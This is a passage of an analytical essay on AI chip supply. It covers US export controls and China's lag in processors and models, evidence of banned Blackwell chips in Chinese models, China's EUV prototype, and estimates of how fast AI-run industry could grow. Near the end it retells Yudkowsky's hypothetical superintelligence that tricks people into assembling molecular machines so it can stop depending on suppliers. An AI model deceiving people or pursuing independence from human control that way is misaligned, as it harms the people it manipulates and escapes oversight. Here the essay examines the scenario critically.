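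The five-year lag in processors slightly understates how far behind SMIC is. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process fits less circuitry into the same area than TSMC's. Still, it is striking that SMIC got this far without EUV and that the lag didn't grow between the two generations.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The US approved more than four times as many H200s and similar chips in six months. Industry analysts put Huawei's output several times higher than Kessler did, partly because Huawei was using up processors that TSMC had already made. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made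 more than two million of these processors for companies acting on Huawei's behalf.

In a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire, a former US official who favours tight controls, estimated that Huawei's AI chips would provide 5% as much total computing power as NVIDIA's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Sales of AI computing power grew about 2.7-fold in 2025. At that rate, a producer with 5% of the leader's output is where the leader was three years earlier, and one with 2% is four years behind. If the true 2025 figure is three times McGuire's estimate, the lag is still nearly two years.

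Huawei makes up for weaker processors by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend processors and delivers about 1.7 times the computing power of NVIDIA's 72-processor Blackwell rack, but it uses nearly four times as much electricity, according to SemiAnalysis. This suits a country with plenty of electricity if it can make enough processors and memory. Each Ascend processor in the system needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had about 13 million stacks, mostly bought from Samsung before the American ban, enough for 1.6 million processors. It expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000. When the stockpile runs out, memory will probably limit Huawei more than processors do.

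### Why the model gap is smaller

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough estimate of how much a compute shortage should delay a lab. Suppose again that 1% more compute adds as much to the index as 1% better algorithms, and that the leading labs gain 15 points a year.

| Compute compared with the leader's | Shortfall on the index | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 4.5 points | 4 months |
| One quarter | 9 points | 7 months |
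| One tenth | 15 points | 12 months |
| One twentieth | 19 points | 16 months |

On these assumptions, a lab with a quarter to a half of the leader's compute would lag by four to seven months. So a large gap in chips produces a fairly small gap in time, even if no one evades the rules.

But Chinese labs seem to have much less than a quarter. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was one of the largest Chinese training runs of 2026. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* estimates that it used about 2,000–3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the run cost at most about $26 million. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024. If half of that went on its largest model, OpenAI spent nine times as much on one model two years earlier, and the table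 would predict a lag of about a year.

The actual lag is shorter, possibly because compute matters less than assumed in the table. Another possible reason is that followers have an easier task than leaders, because they know that the result is possible, can read published research and can learn from the leader's models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, passes on some of the stronger model's ability with far less compute than the original training took. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, so copying from Claude is unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's success.

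### Banned chips, rented chips

Unemployment Labs found direct evidence of restricted hardware in the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Before training begins, software fills the weights with pseudo-random values. An NVIDIA chip splits this job among its processor cores, so the pattern of values depends on the number of cores, which is 132 for Hopper and 148 or 152 for Blackwell. A trace of the starting values remains after training, so the researchers calculated the patterns that different chips would produce and searched the trained weights for matches.

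Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips. Nobody has reported an American licence for exporting those chips to China. The method correctly identified the hardware of all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, so the matches are hard to dismiss. The matches are weaker evidence about training, since a lab could set a model's starting values on one chip and train it on another. They also can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

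The newest models available to examine from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched the older Hopper chips. Comparing these five labs with the four that had switched to Blackwell could be a cleaner test than comparing China with the US. If Blackwell gives a large advantage, the four should pull ahead.

Many of the Blackwell chips may have been in rented data centres abroad. The 2023 rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but did not clearly stop them from renting time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shortly before the new rule,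 Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* treated renting Blackwell chips abroad as legal. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from foreign rentals and another 7% from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the chip ban. The rule requires a data centre to get a licence before giving a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Blackwell chip counts for about two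 and a half H100s, so the limit is roughly 300 Blackwells. Unemployment Labs' best estimate of the number of chips used is above that for every Blackwell training run.

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China," according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. If the US managed to end both renting and smuggling, China would have about 60% of the compute in the forecast. Under the assumptions behind the table of delays, that would set Chinese labs back a little under three months. The delay would be much longer for a lab that rents nearly all its chips than for one with its own data centres.

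### Learning to build an EUV machine

Distillation lets a lab copy some of a rival's work over an ordinary internet connection. Chipmaking is much harder to copy because people learn a lot of it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. China's attempt to build an EUV machine is the clearest example.

An EUV machine fires a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second to produce EUV light. Air and ordinary lenses absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors, which ASML buys from Zeiss. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, who relied on reverse engineering and parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made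 a working chip.

Reuters also described about 100 recent graduates who took apart components from lithography machines and tried to put them back together. This is a slow way to learn what ASML's staff already know, but newcomers have to do it when the drawings aren't enough.

The team's biggest problem was the optics. It had hired former ASML engineers, including a former head of light-source technology, who brought what ASML's staff knew. But people at suppliers such as Zeiss hold much of the knowledge needed to make the machine work, so a rival would have to hire or retrain experts from many companies.

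The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and chipmakers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. Going from prototype to chips in three to five years would be very fast. The Chinese team has good reason to hope for this because ASML has already shown that the design works. But making a chip is much easier than running a machine around the clock at a cost that customers will pay. The dates also come from unnamed sources, and projects like this usually run late.

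Tacit knowledge accumulates with practice. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's most advanced AI chips came out usable, up from 20% a year earlier. SMIC and Huawei gained this knowledge by making chips in volume, which they could do only because they already had fabs full of foreign machines.

### Who can cut off a developer

In this case governments had far more leverage than suppliers, and they often used it against the suppliers' wishes. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200. A chipmaker gains little by cutting off a paying customer. A shortage also makes it easier for a government to restrict sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA. NVIDIA's Colette Kress replied that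 the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips.

How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on what the developer already has. The US can't take back an H800 that is running in a Chinese data centre, but it can act quickly against rented chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. Restrictions on memory take effect once China's stockpile runs out, and restrictions on lithography matter most years later, when China needs the next generation of chips.

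The November rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to have chips made abroad through a front company, as Huawei did at TSMC. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries and packaging firms must now treat more advanced chips from unapproved designers as restricted, with fewer ways to show that a chip is not.

China also has leverage because it produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. It suspended its ban on selling gallium to the US as part of a trade truce in November 2025, and extended the suspension a year later even though it objected to the new chip rule. According to Hindustan Times, Beijing could have retaliated without announcing anything new by letting the suspension expire. Washington therefore has to consider what US chipmakers might lose each time it tightens the rules.

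The restrictions also encourage China to stop depending on the restricted chips. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter) that American officials accepted this drawback largely because they thought self-improving AI might be close. They reasoned that if the US built it first, the AI would provide a lasting lead, so losing control over China's chip supply would hardly matter. Farrell doubts that such AI is near, and thinks the strategy makes little sense without it. The measured US lead of a few months fits his worry if progress continues at its recent pace. The lead would matter more if software improvements alone accelerated AI progress. If the leaders moved three times as fast and the followers could not, a four-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old pace.

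A leading developer that lost its suppliers would be worse off than DeepSeek in one respect, because it would have no stronger models to learn from. It would have to rely on its own research and the chips it already had. American developers also depend on US export policy. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements, but the US government could withdraw that exemption.

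President Trump has suggested that he might let NVIDIA sell Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers in two or three years, when newer generations have overtaken them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Chinese labs would then get each generation late, and the US would keep some leverage for as long as those labs preferred NVIDIA's chips to Huawei's. Beijing would also have to agree, and in 2026 it left most of the H200s in Hong Kong.

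## Engineering estimates of production without today's suppliers

China is using human engineers to try to replace ASML. An AI with millions of copies of itself and robots might do it much sooner. If so, there would be much less reason to share Hanson's doubt that autarky would be worth the cost. Nobody can test this yet, but several researchers have estimated how fast industry could grow if AI and robots ran it. Their answers range from doubling every two weeks to growing hardly faster than today. The estimates cover different parts of industry, and the fastest are for parts that need few advanced chips.

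### From better-managed workers to robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, describes a feedback loop in which robots and factories build more robots and factories at a rising speed. Forethought expects this loop to start later and run more slowly than the software loop.

At first AI would direct human workers. It would monitor each job through phone cameras and microphones, give advice, and plan whole factories. Forethought estimates the gain in physical output from three factors.

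| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Ordinary workers get close to the best workers | About 2-fold |
| Ordinary firms get close to the best firms | About 3-fold |
| People who lose office jobs to AI do manual work | About 2-fold |
| All three together | 12-fold, which Forethought rounds to 10 |

The threefold gain from better-run firms looks too high. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a very good manufacturing plant produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps, which would add perhaps 15%. Replacing the threefold gain with this smaller one cuts the total from 12 to between 4 and 5. Forethought's larger gap probably includes firms that own better machines, which advice can't provide.

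Chip factories would gain even less, because labour doesn't limit their output. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines had no spare capacity in 2026, so better-directed workers could help it build new plants but could get little more from existing ones.

In Forethought's next stage, robots do the manual work, so they can make more robots. One of Forethought's two estimates of how quickly their number could double uses figures for American manufacturers, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Forethought's note prints billions by mistake). If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could make this two to four times faster.

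The other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the usual pace does the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this payback time to between one and two years, because new robots need new factories and rushing construction is expensive. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers whose pay is part of a robot's price. The same appendix also gives a figure of "a few years".

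Robots should get cheaper as manufacturers build more of them. According to Forethought, costs across the whole economy halve with about every three doublings of production, and a robot that costs half as much pays for itself in half the time. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that three months each. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold in a little over five years.

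Forethought's last stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that can build a wide range of things. Forethought expects doubling times of days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) treats such comparisons as weak evidence on their own, because nobody knows whether they apply to AI. Forethought also extends the cost trend from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. That is thirty doublings, far more than the history of most products can support.

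### An economy with no workers

Forethought's calculation for American manufacturing includes a lot of food and medicine, which can't become part of a new factory, and leaves out the mines and power stations that factories also need. Binder's method handles both problems.

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry in a year. He adds the equipment and buildings that each industry needs and the rate at which they wear out. He then sets the cost of labour to zero and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

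Suppose an economy has one industry, in which making $1 of goods a year uses $0.40 of materials and requires $0.90 of machines and buildings, $0.06 of which wears out each year. That leaves $0.54 a year for new machines and buildings. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.6 a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.2 years, or about 14 months.

With many industries, the equation becomes

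x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

where x lists the output of every industry, A the materials each industry uses per dollar of output, D the capital it has to replace and B the capital it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate g that such an economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. Binder applies this to 398 American industries, using tables from 2017. With free labour and plants running at their actual hours, he gets 0.61 a year, close to the rate in the example.

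He then adds complications one at a time. The table shows his growth rates converted into doubling times, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Plants staffed around the clock, with normal downtime | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
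| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to people instead of growth | 26 months | 15 months |

None of this requires new technology beyond AI and robots that can do every job. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill argue in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for a self-sustaining loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. Binder's calculation suggests that one reason is that building a second copy of a factory takes no new ideas, while each software improvement may be harder to find than the last.

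Binder thinks a real automated economy could double in four to eight months by changing its methods. It would drop the offices that exist only for human staff and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It would also bring back production methods from as early as 1947, when American factories used more workers and less machinery. This faster estimate has weaker support because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, supplied the limits on how far each kind of equipment could be made cheaper, and Binder says those limits aren't based on measurements.

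The American economy is also far from the mix of industries that would grow fastest. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and two more years to double again. Even by his estimate, an AI would need existing producers for several years.

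An economy that doubled every year would still be growing more slowly than AI computing power did in 2025, when the world's total tripled. Better chip designs, which Binder's assumption of fixed technology excludes, contributed to that growth, as did factory capacity taken from other products. If designs kept improving at the recent rate of about 1.3-fold a year, computing power would grow about 2.6-fold a year in an economy that doubled yearly. Such an industrial explosion could keep computing power growing at roughly its present pace after the capacity taken from other products runs out.

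### Solar power that copies itself in weeks

Energy is the slowest industry in Binder's analysis, so he designed a power system that grows as fast as possible. He judges it by its energy payback time, which is how long the system takes to produce the energy used to build it. In his example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than the panels can replace the energy used to make them.

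Today's solar panels last for decades, and much of their material protects them from the weather. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last longer than it takes to replace itself. Binder's design therefore lasts one year and uses as little material as possible. It uses perovskite tandem cells, which nobody yet produces at large scale. With overnight storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it.

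If building the system were the only use of energy, it could double in about a week (10.4 × ln 2 ≈ 7.2 days). But smelters and factories also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy most of them are too new to have spread that energy over much output. At a growth rate of g per day, the average factory is 1/g days old. Adding up the energy in every factory he expects the system to need, Binder gets a total payback time of 10.4 + 154·g days. Growth has to satisfy

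g × (10.4 + 154·g) = 1

which gives g ≈ 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories bring this to 16 days. His other versions, with shorter power lines or no storage, take between 9 and 23 days.

The result implies that energy needn't keep growth slow if there are plenty of robots to do the work. It doesn't follow that the rest of the economy could double in two weeks. Binder says robots, vehicles and silicon chips need longer supply chains and might limit growth more, but he finds them harder to work out from first principles.

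In his design, an aluminium smelter takes 16 days to use as much energy as went into building it, while the factory that makes the system's power-control chips takes about 150 days. This difference hardly slows his solar-powered system, because only about 1% of the system's energy goes through the chip factory, but it would matter far more in an economy whose main product was computing.

### How many robots anyone can build

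Forethought and Binder assume that robots can multiply quickly once AI can control them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, counted how many robots manufacturers make now and worked out which parts would run out first.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
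| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. Humanoid robots are growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most customers buy them for research or marketing. Robotic arms, which do much of the useful work in factories today, are growing slowest.

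Precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, would run out first. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, manufacturers could build only 500,000 robots a year. Each robot also needs four reducers of another kind, common in elbows, and the world makes about 2 million of those a year, which gives the same limit. A robot with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

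That ceiling is about 30 times current output, and it should rise because Chinese firms are expanding fast and making reducers requires precision of a few micrometres but no cleanroom. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for humanoids jumped at the end of 2027, production of 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of AGI.

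The gap is smaller than it looks, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories. They leave out robots that build robots, although they expect these to matter once large numbers are at work. Their study is therefore better evidence about the first two or three years, before there are enough robots to help, than about later ones.

### The chip factory hidden in the average

Binder's tables contain little information about the factories that matter most to AI. They cover American industry in 2017, two years before anyone sold a chip made with EUV light. Binder also uses capital needs for broad groups of industries, so he assigns a chip factory the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of its group. And he treats the US as a closed economy, although it gets its most advanced AI chips mainly from Taiwan.

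When Binder published the first part of the series, a reader objected that leading-edge chips could be the main limit on an economy's yearly doubling. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long delays by building more capacity. He admitted that he hadn't looked at the question in detail and might be missing a limit hidden inside a larger industry.

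Binder's reply is stronger on cost than on time. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy's doubling time rises only from 11 to 18 months. But he takes the amount of computing needed to match a human brain from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, and the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At the central figure, one server with eight chips replaces about 130 workers. At the top of the range, it replaces one or two and takes nearly five years to pay for itself. Binder agrees that needing that much computing would slow growth a great deal, but he expects software to reduce the requirement quickly.

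In a later part of the series, he allows 90 days to process an advanced wafer and adds a delay before a new chip factory is ready. He assumes that AI cuts most of these delays to about a third. He leaves out the time buyers wait in a queue, because suppliers would have enough capacity in an economy that has already adjusted. That is reasonable for the long run, but an AI trying to stop relying on its suppliers would at first have to wait in that queue.

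Lithography estimates can be checked more directly. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) puts ASML's output at roughly 50 EUV machines a year, which fits the 53 sold in 2023 and 44 in 2024 listed in ASML's annual reports. An engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the US has given a figure of about 65 a quarter, which can't be right. At the engineer's own price of $300 million each, those machines would bring in $19.5 billion a quarter, but ASML's entire revenue for July to September 2026 was €11.7 billion. Elsewhere the engineer gives 65 a year, which is much closer to ASML's reported sales.

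The world stock is roughly 300 machines, counting all of ASML's sales to date. To double it in one year, ASML would have to make about 300 more, six times its present annual output. In the next table, output instead grows 2.8-fold a year, the rate Denain and Rivière give for American fighter planes in the Second World War.

| Year | EUV machines made | World stock at the end of the year | Growth of the stock |
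|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 300 | |
| 1 | 140 | 440 | 47% |
| 2 | 390 | 830 | 89% |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1,930 | 130% |

At wartime speed, the stock would start doubling every year in the third year. That is probably too optimistic, because American car factories could switch to making military vehicles and aircraft, but no idle industry can polish mirrors for EUV machines. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* argues more generally that specialised hardware is a serious obstacle to moving resources quickly from one use to another.

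There are ways around some of the shortage. ASML can make each machine print more wafers an hour, and SMIC already makes 5-nanometre-class chips without EUV. Robots could probably use simpler chips than data centres do. These options suggest that the need for chip factories would delay Binder's industrial explosion by several years rather than prevent it.

The Samsung engineer expects much less from AI. The engineer estimates that if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, growth in leading-edge chip capacity would rise from 14% a year to 17–18% over the next two or three years. The growth rate would be 20–30% higher, but capacity after three years would be only 8–11% greater than it would be at 14% growth.

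A wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and a change early on can cause defects hundreds of steps later. AI could analyse the defects in minutes, but engineers would still have to wait for the wafers. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. Robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in an advanced fab except maintenance and repair.

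The engineer calls the estimate a guess based on experience, and its result depends largely on the short period it covers. Building a fab and bringing it into production takes about that long, so factories that AI had helped to plan would hardly have begun producing. The estimate also leaves out the additional money that would flow into chipmaking. TSMC raised its planned spending by about half between 2025 and 2026 without any AGI, and a technology that could replace most workers would justify far more.

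Capacity also doesn't measure how many working chips a plant produces. If 70% of the chips on a wafer work, as in the engineer's illustration, raising that share to 90% would yield 29% more working chips from the same wafers. AI might plausibly do this at a new plant with many defects, but a mature plant has less to gain.

The engineer's estimate and Binder's yearly doubling can therefore both be roughly right. The engineer's estimate covers the first years after AGI, when nearly all chips come from existing fabs, while Binder's covers an economy that has finished rebuilding itself. How soon an AI could do without today's chipmakers depends on how long the rebuilding takes, which neither of them estimates for chips. A commentator who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a Forethought podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion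 was possible but showed very little about how likely it was.

### Skipping the factories

These estimates mostly assume that AI would build larger and better versions of today's factories. Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could bypass such factories. In a 2008 book chapter, he described an AI that learns to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make the molecules to order. It then pays or tricks somebody into mixing the mailed vials. The proteins assemble themselves into a primitive machine that follows instructions and builds a better machine, and so on. He imagined that this might take about a week once the AI could predict the shapes that proteins fold into.

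The AI in Yudkowsky's story still buys from suppliers, but only a few vials from laboratories with many competitors. Living things show that part of the idea is possible. Bacteria copy themselves within hours from common materials, and every cell contains ribosomes, which build proteins by following genetic instructions. Yudkowsky presents his story as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, because he thinks something much smarter than he is would find a better method.

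To replace TSMC, though, the tiny machines would have to produce devices that compute, in large quantities and without years of experiments. Critics reply that this is the step that needs evidence, and that Yudkowsky asserts it without showing how it would work. Yudkowsky relies on *Nanosystems* (1992), a book by the physicist and engineer Eric Drexler, which analyses machines that place molecules precisely. The book covers what such machines could do in much more detail than how anyone would build the first one.

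The best evidence against the critics is the brain, which computes using very little power and grows from food. But growing a brain takes years, and a self-improving AI would have to adapt its software to whatever the new machines produced. Binder adds that the fastest-growing algae can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy. Advanced nanotechnology might avoid those limits, but he leaves it out of his main estimates.

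Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020, and researchers now use AI to design new proteins, but no self-improving molecular machine has followed. This counts against the part of the story that treats protein folding as the main obstacle. It is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because AlphaFold predicts shapes and doesn't plan research.

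### Estimating one technology at a time

In July 2026 Epoch AI argued that disputes like this one call for estimates of how difficult particular technologies are to build. Researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but have rarely made such estimates. Epoch AI proposes that they define one technology precisely, state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many workers it can replace and how fast it thinks, and then estimate the time and resources the AI would need to build the technology. The only public example Epoch AI could think of was Binder's solar power system.

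Epoch AI suggests first asking what a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could build within a few years. This is a response to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. Smarter AIs could build the same technologies, and for any others, the argument would at least be about what extra ability they would require.

Epoch AI points to cases where such reasoning worked. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. Epoch AI concedes that it chose successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's equation also showed only that such a rocket was possible, not when one would be built, which is what matters for an AI that depends on TSMC.

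For chips, an estimate would define the technology as a factory that can make advanced processors and everything needed to build another such factory, including the lithography machines. It could start from ASML's history with EUV lithography, which took 18 years to get from a first prototype to chips on sale. It would have to separate the time engineers spent thinking, which AI might cut to almost nothing, from the time they spent waiting for parts, tests and money. Removing the thinking time would leave nine years if thinking took half of the 18, and 3.6 years if it took four fifths.
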